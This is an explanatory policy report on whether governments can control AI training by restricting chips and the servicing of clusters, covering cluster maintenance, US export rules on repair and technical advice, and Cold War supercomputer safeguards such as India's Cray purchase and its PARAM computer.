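# Effectiveness of controls on AI compute hardware and the expertise needed to run it

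## What a large AI training cluster needs and who keeps it running

AI compute controls are government rules that limit who can obtain or use the specialised chips that companies use to train large AI models. The best known are export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has used them since October 2022 to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and has revised them several times.

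Companies train large models on training clusters, which are thousands of chips connected by a fast network and working on one model. Someone has to install the cluster, find its faults, replace its parts and update its software, and some of the people with the skills to do this are employed by the companies that sold it. A government can also control training by forbidding suppliers to send engineers, ship spare parts, give advice or rent out computing time over a network. Whether such a ban would stop anyone from training a large model or only inconvenience them depends a good deal on how much of the work suppliers do.

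### The machines

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA is the leading maker. Until about 2024, its standard product for training was a server with eight GPUs. *HardwareDx*, a paper on machine repair at Google (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), describes one with eight H100 GPUs on a tray, plus ordinary processors, memory, network switches, a motherboard and many kinds of cable. Fans blow air over metal fins on the chips, and cooling units in the room then pass the heat to chilled water (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*).

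In NVIDIA's newer designs, a whole rack, a steel cabinet a little over two metres tall, works as one machine. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes one such rack, the GB300 NVL72. It has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two ordinary processors, and nine switch trays, each with two switch chips. Every GPU has 18 ports for NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection between chips, and each port leads to a different switch chip, so any of the 72 GPUs can reach any other through a single switch chip. The H100 server linked only eight GPUs this way, at half the speed.

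Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, counted 5,184 copper cables for NVLink alone in the GB200 NVL72, the previous version of the same rack. They put its power draw at about 120 kilowatts (kW), against about 40 kW for a dense rack of air-cooled H100 servers and at most 12 kW for a rack of general-purpose servers. Supermicro, which builds servers around NVIDIA's chips, rates its own GB200 rack at 125 to 135 kW. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Air cannot remove heat this concentrated, so liquid runs through metal plates on the hottest chips, and a unit with a pump and heat exchanger transfers the heat to the building's water.

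The building's power and cooling therefore limit which hardware it can hold. Patel and colleagues expected most early buyers to choose a version that spread the 72 chips over two racks of about 66 kW each, because few data centres could support 120 kW in one. Liquid cooling is an old technique, but as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out, it had long been confined to government supercomputers and Google's own machines, so most commercial operators had little experience with it when they started using it. Suppliers do sell workarounds, such as a Supermicro unit that releases a rack's heat into the air, for buildings without cooling towers or a water supply.

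### From delivery to a training run

NVIDIA's *Infrastructure Services* begin with planning, design and off-site preparation before the racks arrive. Crews then set the racks in place on site and connect them to power, coolant and the network. Staff check that each rack has the 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and eight power shelves listed in NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist*. The management software can recognise all of these automatically from a factory inventory file, or staff can write the entry for each device themselves.

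Updating firmware, the low-level software inside each component, takes more care. On a compute tray, staff first update the management controller, a small separate computer that lets them monitor and restart the tray remotely. They then cut the power completely, update the tray's main firmware, and cut the power again. If they skip a power cut, the controller can end up in an inconsistent state and the new firmware may never take effect. Switch trays have a different sequence, with a reboot after each stage. NVIDIA publishes these steps on its documentation site, along with the usual reasons they fail.

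A cluster also needs several separate networks. NVLink connects the chips within a rack, a second network carries traffic between racks during training, a third connects the machines to storage and users, and a fourth is for management. Much of the remote work in a modern data centre depends on the management network, which lets engineers read temperatures and fan speeds or reinstall an operating system.

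The operator, meaning the organisation whose staff run the cluster day to day, next sets up scheduling software such as Slurm or Kubernetes, which assigns jobs to machines. Training is awkward to schedule because a job needs all its machines at once. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 eight-GPU servers (504 GPUs) whose main training job used 60 of the servers. The job would lock up at the start if it had only some of the 60, so the scheduler makes it wait until all 60 are available.

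The servers then go through acceptance tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes stress-testing the GPUs, processor and connections of every new or repaired server for two to two and a half hours, with further tests for whole GB300 racks. Such testing often finds simple faults. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that problems on the two clusters used by the OLMo 2 language model team ranged from badly seated cables to servers listed in the wrong order in the communication software. The team called its hardware vendors "indispensable" during this testing period, after which the two clusters ran about equally reliably.

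Dust from a construction site can also get onto optical connectors and make network links fail intermittently, according to *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a paper on the company's network equipment. The paper says operators then disable the bad links to protect the rest. It uses "Time-to-AI" to mean the interval between installing the GPUs and running a full-scale training job. As an example of speed, it cites xAI's Colossus cluster, which reached full capacity in four months.

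Some faults appear only when the cluster runs at full size. Lablup's cluster had shown no major problem in early checks, but when the job grew to 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of minutes. Although each server's traffic looked normal by itself, together the servers were sending the storage system many small, scattered requests instead of the large, orderly ones the programmers had intended. Changing how the software split its files and adjusting the storage settings cut the start-up time to under eight minutes.

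After that, machines in the cluster regularly break and need repair. At Google, according to Wen and colleagues, monitoring software detects a fault and takes the machine out of service. Tests then run for hours, and a diagnosis program identifies which of more than 100 replaceable parts is probably at fault. A technician reseats or swaps the part, and the tests run again. If several rounds fail, expert technicians handle the case manually. Repairs need to be fast because the chips work in lockstep, so one failed machine often halts the entire run. To limit the loss, the training software saves its progress at intervals, which were about two and a quarter hours for most of Lablup's run.

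### Who does which job, and from where

| Job | Who usually does it | Hands on site? |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling and testing racks before shipment | Server builder | No, at the factory |
| Connecting power, coolant and cables | Data-centre crews, server builder | Yes |
| Installing and commissioning the cluster | Manufacturer's field engineers or an authorised partner | Partly |
| Updating firmware and management software | Operator, with the manufacturer's help | Rarely |
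| Diagnosing faults | Operator's engineers, manufacturer's remote support | Rarely |
| Replacing parts | Data-centre technicians, sometimes the manufacturer's engineers | Yes |
| Running and repairing the training software | Operator and model developer | No |

The manufacturer's share of the work is largest at the start. In NVIDIA's (2025) reference design for clusters of eight-GPU B300 servers, NVIDIA specialists lead installation and commissioning, and the customer then takes over daily operation. NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) require buyers of any system with more than four GPUs to also buy installation from NVIDIA, a reseller or an authorised provider.

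Later support is mostly remote. NVIDIA's standard support for these DGX systems, its own-brand machines, includes remote help with hardware and software, while on-site engineers and spares kept at the customer's premises cost extra. According to NVIDIA's *Enterprise Support Services*, its account managers work remotely, as do the engineers it offers for cluster set-up and job scheduling. Before NVIDIA sends someone to replace network equipment, diagnostic tests have to identify the faulty part.

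People still have to do the repairs by hand, and NVIDIA keeps control of much of that work. Its service manual for the GB200 rack (NVIDIA, 2025) lists only three components that customers can obtain and replace themselves: power supplies, the modules that manage them, and cache drives. For anything else, customers are to contact NVIDIA. These limits come from contracts and parts supply. A competent technician willing to lose the support contract can open a tray, but still needs a replacement part.

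NVIDIA's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, makes the physical work easier. NVIDIA reported in 2026 that the rack's trays have no internal cables or hoses, which cuts assembly from nearly two hours to five minutes, and that staff can replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) adds that GPU health checks that once took a server offline for hours now run while the server is working. NVIDIA has a strong commercial incentive to make its machines less dependent on scarce specialists. As it does so, withholding those specialists probably hurts a customer less with each generation, at least for repairs.

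NVIDIA is also only one of many suppliers. Supermicro sells rack integration, testing and on-site installation, and NVIDIA says the supply chain for its racks includes more than 80 partners. Five organisations ran the cluster in Lablup's report: SK Telecom handled cloud operations, Upstage developed the model, Lablup provided the management software, NVIDIA looked after the hardware and VAST Data managed storage. Lablup argues that none of them could have found the eight-hour fault alone. This claim should be treated with some caution because Lablup sells software for such shared monitoring, but the case does show that expertise was spread across several firms. It also shows that a serious fault can be fixed without touching the chips.

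### Four things a government can restrict

Chips, complete servers, and the network equipment that connects them are the obvious targets for controls. Hardware controls work before the sale, because the government that licensed a machine has little direct control over it once it has crossed the border.

Servicing covers what a supplier provides after a sale: installation, maintenance, repair, spare parts, software updates and technical advice. A cluster needs these services for years, so a government has repeated opportunities to block them. This gives it less leverage over buyers who never had a support contract. NVIDIA's terms end its services when a machine changes owner, so someone who buys diverted servers from a middleman starts without official support, regardless of the law.

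Some of the knowledge needed to run a cluster is written down, and NVIDIA's checklists and manuals are on the open web. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice or from experienced colleagues and find hard to write down. For example, an engineer may glance at a set of error messages and suspect a loose cable, but be unable to give a rule for reaching that conclusion. People pass on this skill when they change jobs, train others or work side by side, so a government that wants to restrict it has to regulate what people do.

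A good part of a repair expert's tacit knowledge can be built into software. Google's engineers used to write diagnosis rules by hand for every new type of machine. Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on past repairs and on faults that experts had labelled. The model identifies faulty components with more than 95% precision and recall (few false alarms and few misses), and it cut downtime on GPU machines by 18.3%. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a different platform, which ran training jobs on roughly 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators in 2025, software could handle most disruptions without human help after a few months of development. However, Google's system needed many months of expert labelling for each platform and a repair history that few others have, and people still handle the hardest cases.

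Remote access, or cloud access, means using chips in somebody else's data centre, usually by renting them. The renter needs no hardware or technicians of its own because the data centre's owner provides both, quite possibly under a full support contract with NVIDIA. Restrictions on exports and servicing can therefore miss such a customer altogether. US law applies different rules to these four targets, and those rules have different gaps.

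### What counts as effective

People who argue about whether controls work often have different results in mind. Five of these results are worth distinguishing, and each can be judged only by comparison with what would have happened without the control.

The strongest effect a control can have is denial, which means the target cannot train a model of a given size at all. Delay means it can do so only later, which matters more when the field moves quickly. NVIDIA shipped the GB200 rack in 2024 and the GB300 in 2025, and scheduled Vera Rubin for the second half of 2026, so a cluster that starts a year late is about one hardware generation behind. Controls can also add costs, which include middlemen's margins, larger stocks of spares and higher wages for scarce engineers, but a rich company or a determined state may simply pay them.

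When performance drops, the cluster still runs but does less useful work, because machines sit idle or the network is slow. This is easy to overlook because the number of chips stays the same. If a 10,000-chip cluster loses a tenth of its working time to poor maintenance, the effect is about the same as having 1,000 fewer chips.

Better visibility means that a government learns where machines are, who runs them and what they do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that regulators would want to know which devices belong to a cluster because a developer could otherwise report some of its training and conceal the rest. Visibility can also conflict with the other four results. Under NVIDIA's terms, customers register their machines and supply diagnostic data when they ask for help, and those who pay for four-hour parts replacement must report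 any move to a new site. A supplier that stops servicing a cluster may make it slower and more expensive to run, but will also know less about it.

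## What US export law says about installing, repairing and advising

The main US rules on AI hardware are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They deal mostly with goods, software and technical information that cross borders. A technician's labour is none of these, so the EAR cover servicing only in some circumstances. Whether a repair is legal can depend on how the machine reached its owner, who uses it, what the technician teaches people on site, and sometimes the technician's nationality.

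### Why a service usually falls outside the EAR

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, people may act without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. Most of the requirements apply to exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, and an engineer who flies to Shanghai only to tighten a loose cable does none of these.

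BIS long took the same view of cloud computing. It advised that a company renting out computing capacity provides a service outside the EAR, because it sends the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and notes that BIS departed from it in a November 2026 rule on remote access. The firm also thinks it is unclear whether Congress has given BIS the authority for every part of that rule. A general licence requirement for repair work might well face the same objection.

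The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons, control "defense services" directly. The definition, which CustomsMobile reproduces, includes assisting or training foreign persons in the repair, maintenance, operation or use of military equipment, in the United States or abroad. An American company therefore needs permission to send someone to fix a foreign air force's radar, even if the engineer brings no parts and reveals no secrets. The EAR contain no control this general on services for AI chips.

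### When know-how counts as an export

The EAR control some of the information an engineer carries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. The information can take any form, including a manual, a conversation or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. But people need a licence only for technology on the bureau's control list, which uses its own terms.

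BIS defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. Its archived *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that information must serve all six purposes to count as "use" technology, and the current definition still joins them with "and". A list entry that controls only "use" technology therefore does not cover a supplier's guide that explains how to install a server and replace its power supplies but not how to overhaul or refurbish it. If an entry names some of the six elements individually, however, those elements are enough, so an entry that named "repair" could cover the same guide. BIS could control considerably more server know-how by rewording a few entries.

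To fall under the control list, information must also be "required" for the controlled item. BIS counts only the portion that is peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled level of performance. The FAQs add that information probably belongs in EAR99 if it would not help an operator copy or improve the machine's design and the work has no direct link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. EAR99 is the residual class of items that the EAR cover but the control list does not specifically name, and most EAR99 exports need no licence. Much of the information needed to keep a cluster running, such as the order of firmware updates, looks like EAR99 at most. The EAR also exclude published information, so anyone may follow the manuals that NVIDIA puts on the open web.

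The same tests apply when the listener is in the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign national, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The company must get whatever licence it would need to send the information there. So a chip maker could need a licence to teach controlled technology to a Chinese employee at its own headquarters. These rules restrict teaching, but they do much less to restrict someone who already has the skill.

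A question and answer printed in the regulations shows most clearly how the law treats that skill. A company explains that its engineers install and repair equipment using experience and inside knowledge that go beyond the customer's manuals. It asks whether it may send such an engineer to a site in Country Group D:1, which includes China, if he does the work without passing any of this on. The Bureau of Industry and Security answers that this is not a "release" of technology and needs no licence, as long as the circumstances stay within a standing permission called License Exception TSU.

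The law was once stricter. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was then called, published the same question alongside a wider definition of "release", which included applying abroad any personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States. Under that wording, an engineer exported technology just by using skills learned in the United States to do a job in another country. This was about as close as an export rule can come to controlling tacit knowledge, and the present answer no longer includes it. A government that wanted to keep engineers at home could reuse the old wording.

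According to the General Technology Note, which CustomsMobile also reproduces, TSU covers only the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair products that the seller exported under a licence or a licence exception. It does not cover design or production know-how. Suppliers may use TSU to train a customer's engineers if the training is what they normally provide and draws on the standard manuals. More advanced training must be listed on a licence and must stop if BIS suspends that licence. Buyers of smuggled servers cannot receive technology or training under TSU.

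### Servicing a machine that arrived illegally

General Prohibition Ten, the broadest restriction on servicing in the EAR, covers smuggled hardware. Nobody may sell, store, use, transport "or otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The ban applies to people of any nationality, and no licence exception overrides it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* repeats the ban and lists the penalties for wilful violations, which are up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The bureau can also deny an offender access to American goods.

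"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS has also warned exporters not to deliberately avoid learning relevant facts. A field engineer who finds a rack of new NVIDIA servers in a Chinese data centre with the serial numbers scratched off would struggle to claim ignorance.

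"Service" probably includes repair. BIS appears to read the word broadly, since its May 2026 guidance, discussed below, treats servicing by data-centre operators as something it could have told them to stop. A defence lawyer could argue that the word covers only commercial dealings, because it comes at the end of a long list of them, such as financing and freight forwarding. That argument seems weak, and even if it succeeded, a technician who runs the machine to test a repair could still be liable, because "use" is also on the list.

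General Prohibition Ten applies to some Chinese chips as well. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that Chinese makers had probably developed or produced advanced chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, in violation of US controls, so using them risks a violation too. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* interprets the warning as covering other activities involving the chips as well as their use. An engineer who maintains an Ascend cluster therefore takes a legal risk, even in a third country and if no American company handled the machines.

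### The supercomputer rule

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022) announced controls on chips and equipment for Chinese supercomputers. The controls depend on what the buyer will do with an item, so they can cover items that the seller could otherwise export freely.

A supercomputer, for this purpose, is a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 at single precision (32-bit numbers), within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. In its notes, BIS gives the volume as 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet high. Empty space between racks counts towards the volume, and adjacent floors can count too.

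NVIDIA rates an H100 at about 67 trillion double-precision calculations a second, so about 1,500 of them reach the threshold. That is about three times as many as in the 504-GPU cluster in Lablup's report, but few for a company training the largest models today. Double precision is an odd measure for AI, because companies train models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, but most large H100 clusters still reach the threshold.

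The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* prohibits people from exporting, re-exporting or transferring listed items that they know are destined for a covered supercomputer. Sending a replacement circuit board can break this rule, but the rule does not apply to a technician who plugs in a board that is already on site, because doing so exports nothing.

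### What Americans may not do

The US-person rule is the part of the EAR that comes closest to regulating work. It applies to American citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees wherever they are, to companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and to anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese engineer who diagnoses faults remotely from an office in Santa Clara is therefore a US person while he is there.

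The current rule is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, under *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*. Without a licence, US persons may not support nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, though in most cases the ban covers only specified countries. They also need a licence to support military-intelligence activities or organisations in China, Russia and several other states. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist these ends, and the rule names servicing as an example. These restrictions apply even if the equipment is not American and no information changes hands.

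A separate part, added in October 2022, covers chip factories. It requires a licence to ship, install or service foreign-made items for the production of advanced chips in China and other countries in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. For logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, "advanced" means a 16/14-nanometre process or better, or any design with non-planar transistors. BIS reviews most applications with a presumption of denial. Under this part, an American needs a licence to maintain a foreign-made etching machine in an advanced Chinese factory, but not to maintain an AI cluster that contains the factory's chips.

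BIS narrowed the chip-factory part in October 2023, effective November 17. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the change better focused the restrictions and wrote earlier agency guidance into the rule. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* recounts that BIS wanted to avoid making it too hard for Americans to work for companies from the United States and close allies. The current text therefore exempts individual Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country, unless owners from a D:5 country hold a majority of it. An American who services machines for a Dutch toolmaker is exempt as an individual, but she needs a licence for work she does in a second job with a Chinese toolmaker. Clerical staff are also exempt. The servicing ban on foreign-made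 tools applies only at sites that produce advanced chips.

BIS can also act without amending the rule, by telling a specific person or company that an activity needs a licence because it could support one of the forbidden ends. If officials believed that a Chinese cluster served military intelligence, they could tell every American firm maintaining it that the work required a licence.

### BIS's guidance on AI clusters since 2025

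The Bureau of Industry and Security came closest to restricting work on AI training in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 13, 2025). The statement lists activities that may require a licence, including exporting chips to a cloud provider that will train models for companies from D:5 countries, and switching chips the provider already has to such work. It also lists any service or employment through which a US person may assist the training.

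The sentence that introduces the list limits it to cases where an American knows that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so it does not bar help with every Chinese training run. Lawyers writing for Mondaq took the statement to mean that training for a Chinese company is a red flag, a sign that should prompt further checks, and they are probably right. An American who tunes the network of a Chinese shopping company's cluster breaks no rule by that alone, but has good reason to find out who else uses the cluster. BIS also warns in the statement that it may put a foreign firm that trains models with such uses on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms it names, even if the firm has violated nothing.

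Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to export advanced AI chips to China with a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for some chips, such as the NVIDIA H200 and AMD MI325X. To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance (TPP), the Export Administration Regulations' measure of computing power, below 21,000. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, while the chips in NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks exceed the TPP limit.

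The exporter has to certify a good deal:

- Sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers.
- The total computing power of the product shipped to China and Macau will be at most half of what American customers have received.
- No military or weapons-related user will receive the chips or get remote access to them.
- The buyer has described its security and its checks on customers, and has listed remote users from China and seven other places.
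- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment.

Cloud providers must also promise not to share the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained on the chips with users they have not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments from a third country and sales to Chinese companies' data centres abroad still face a presumption of denial.

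These conditions restrict who may use the chips but not who may install or repair them. Since TSU covers products exported under a licence, a Chinese company that gets H200s this way can apparently also get manuals, basic training and visiting engineers from the supplier. BIS could restrict this support in individual licences, as it has sometimes restricted what suppliers may tell customers.

The most direct official statement on servicing AI hardware came on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The guidance confirmed that companies still needed a licence to supply a Chinese firm's data centre in a country such as Malaysia. Companies had become unsure of this because BIS introduced the requirement in November 2023 but moved it in January 2025 into the AI Diffusion Rule,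 a worldwide licensing scheme that it then declined to enforce. For anyone who had bought chips in the meantime, the confirmation meant that if the sale had broken the rules, General Prohibition Ten might make it illegal to keep the machines running.

BIS answered that "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise follow the EAR need not stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, observe that BIS neither defined "bona fide" nor gave a timetable. The answer also does not mention outside suppliers. An operator's own staff can presumably keep replacing parts, but a manufacturer's lawyer might hesitate to approve sending an engineer on that basis. BIS's November 2026 rule restricting remote access also formally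 rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists no new restriction on repair or advice in that rule, so in early December 2026 the May guidance appeared to be BIS's most recent statement on servicing.

### One broken server in China

Suppose an eight-GPU H100 server in a Chinese data centre stops working because of a badly seated cable. A technician opens the server, reseats the cable and runs a test, but brings no parts and teaches nobody anything.

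| Technician | Legal server, civilian user | Smuggled server, and the technician knows | Legal server, military-intelligence user |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited without a licence |
| Foreigner employed by the manufacturer, working outside the US | Allowed | Prohibited | No ban on the technician personally; an American employer needs a licence |
| Independent Chinese shop | Allowed | Prohibited on paper | Outside the US-person rule |

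A "legal server" might be one that the owner bought under a January 2026 licence. If a civilian owner later passes it to the army without permission, that transfer is a violation, and the middle column applies to anyone who knows about it.

Service by a manufacturer's foreign employee is the hardest case because the answer depends on the company's legal structure. If NVIDIA itself holds the service contract, it is bound as a US person even if the engineer it sends is Taiwanese. A subsidiary incorporated in Singapore is not a US person, but a branch office there is. American managers who knowingly arrange for the subsidiary to visit a military-intelligence customer are still providing support themselves.

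Bringing a replacement for a dead GPU into China needs a licence whoever carries it, because the replacement is a restricted chip. If the server is legal, the manufacturer's engineer may teach the owner's staff what is in the standard manual. He needs a licence to show them controlled diagnostic methods that go beyond the manual, because doing so exports technology.

US export law is weakest against Chinese repair shops, which the owners of smuggled servers are most likely to use. These shops face the same ban on knowingly servicing smuggled servers as everyone else, but American investigators have no authority to enter a workshop in Shenzhen. BIS can put a shop on the Entity List, and prosecutors can charge its owner and seek his arrest if he travels abroad. Neither threat is likely to deter a small business that has no American customers and takes its spare parts from broken machines.

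## The case for withholding suppliers' engineers, and the Cold War supercomputer precedent

Supporters of restricting servicing accept that some chips will cross the border illegally. They think the buyer then needs people to keep the machines working, and that most of the people who can do so work for a few companies that obey US law. Their case depends on repair shops beyond the reach of American investigators, such as one in Shenzhen, being bad at repairing training clusters.

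### Why servicing might be a point of control

Large machines break down steadily. If, for illustration, 2% of a cluster's working servers failed each month in ways the owner's staff could not repair, about 62% would still work after two years. The owner would have lost more than a third of its computing power without anyone seizing a chip. Taking parts from failed servers slows the decline, but only until the usable parts run out. The remaining servers may also run below capacity if nobody on site knows how to tune the network.

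People who can prevent this are scarce. Google's repair software needed many months of expert labelling, the OLMo 2 team found its hardware vendors indispensable while testing new clusters, and NVIDIA lets owners of GB200 racks replace only three kinds of component themselves. These cases are decent evidence that expert help matters, but all these operators could call a supplier, so the cases do not show how badly an operator without one would do.

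Suppliers are also easier to regulate than buyers. To control chips, officials have to track each shipment through a chain of middlemen, whereas a ban on servicing applies to a few large firms that have American business to lose. People who want to ban the servicing of chipmaking tools in China make the same argument. NVIDIA already refuses to support smuggled systems.

Because a machine needs service for years, a government can also offer that service as a reward. Goodman, Levin and colleagues, a group of American and Russian computer specialists that included one from the Arzamas-16 nuclear weapons centre, proposed this for Russia soon after the Cold War in *High-Performance Computing*. Under one of their plans, Russian and American researchers would jointly supervise a small supercomputer in Russia. The supplier would add processors, memory and software each year that the Russians kept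 their promise not to divert the machine (use it for forbidden work or pass it on).

Service staff can also act as informal inspectors. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, described this in September 1998 testimony that appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). A recent law required his department to visit every powerful computer that American companies sold to some 50 countries, including Russia and China. When his staff had doubts about a buyer, they often found that the manufacturer had visited for warranty work or repairs in the previous two or three weeks and could give some reassurance about the computer's location and use. Reinsch wanted to put recently visited machines at the bottom of the inspection list, because sending someone abroad for six weeks to check 20 computers cost $30,000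 to $40,000.

Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the subcommittee that held the hearing, asked whether the department was taking the companies' word for it, and Reinsch replied that the law did not allow that. The senator had good reason to ask, because a company that earns money from a customer is not a neutral source on what the customer does. According to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), an IBM subsidiary had just pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine over 17 computers that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

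Monitoring is also a weak reason for a ban, because a supplier that withdraws its engineers learns less about the cluster. US policy on supercomputers during the Cold War is the closest precedent for restricting the servicing of AI clusters, but it supports supervised access more than withdrawal, because the United States mostly chose to have suppliers' staff on site.

### The Supercomputer Safeguards Plan

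In the 1980s supercomputers were so rare that officials could keep track of each one. Even in the early 1990s Cray Research, the American market leader, had only a little over 300 of its main models in use worldwide. The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their supercomputer exports. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) describes the Supercomputer Safeguards Plan that followed as a set of informal guidelines that a working group led by the Commerce Department negotiated with manufacturers.

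The fullest account of the policy is *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. For the first seven years the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they switched to a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops), a speed rating that plays much the same role as TPP in today's chip rules. They raised the threshold to 1,500 Mtops in early 1994.

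Goodman, Levin and colleagues divide the plan's conditions into "hard" controls, which prevent misuse, and "soft" controls, which detect it. Under the hard controls, the site had to keep people from restricted countries away from the machine, limit who received passwords, and run only approved applications. The site also could not connect the computer to a network or remote terminals. The soft controls required someone to inspect the usage logs every day, look for attempted break-ins, and record how each program ran and how much processor time it used.

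The logs could show that a user had run a large program overnight, but they were not enough to identify the problem it was solving, because aircraft and missile designers can run very similar calculations.

Johnston judges that the system worked until the mid to late 1980s, because early supercomputers were large and few and needed prolonged vendor support, which made it hard to acquire and use one in secret. Goodman and colleagues go further, calling the controls effective "beyond reasonable expectations" and finding few examples of Western machines reaching hostile countries covertly. Both judgements seem fair, though a diversion that stayed secret would not have been counted. It is also impossible to tell how much of the success came from servicing, because a room-sized, $10 million machine that is one of only a few hundred is easy to find even if nobody repairs it.

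By the late 1990s the government had left most of the monitoring to the suppliers. Export licences could still require log inspections and short-notice visits, but Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded checking the safeguards as the exporter's responsibility.

### India's Cray and the PARAM

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. By December 1986, after a year of deadlock, India and the United States had tentatively agreed on the sale of a $15 million machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The computer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150. American officials worried that India would also use it to design nuclear weapons, or that the technology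 would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

Much of the dispute was over who would run the machine. The United States had wanted Americans to operate it and be able to make surprise inspections, and India objected that this infringed its sovereignty. The terms were secret, but the newspaper reported a widespread belief that Washington had dropped both demands. India had some bargaining power because it had also shown interest in a Japanese computer.

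The buyer, the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF), says it chose a Cray X-MP/14 in 1988 and dedicated it on 25 March 1989. The Stanford study gives the year as 1986, but the governments were still negotiating then. The controls helped to delay the machine by several years.

The restrictions on users also had some effect. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites an Indian press report that the centre turned away scientists who wanted to do urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and for missiles. Cray pointed to this report while trying to sell India a second machine, so it had an interest in showing that safeguards worked. Still, the Indian press presented the episode as a grievance against the Americans, which makes it more believable. If Washington had in fact given up on having American operators, access rules could keep out military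 users even with Indians running the computer.

Cray never delivered the second machine, a $10 million computer it built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years about how to make sure nobody used it for weapons, and India pulled out in December 1992. By then the model was obsolete and Cray could not find another buyer. The company kept the machine on the factory floor to test spare parts.

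India had meanwhile spent about $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the PARAM. Its engineers linked many small processors to work together on one problem. Goodman and colleagues describe a 1992 model with 64 processors, which combined Intel's i860 chip with the transputer, a British chip with built-in connections to its neighbours. Anyone could buy these parts. The manufacturer had made more than a million transputers, so there was little prospect of controlling them.

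Auerbach reports that the latest PARAM sold for $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than Cray's best models. Buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. A Cray executive complained that the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran a campaign group called the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, thought the episode "vindicates our policy", since India could not easily buy a supercomputer and had to build its own.

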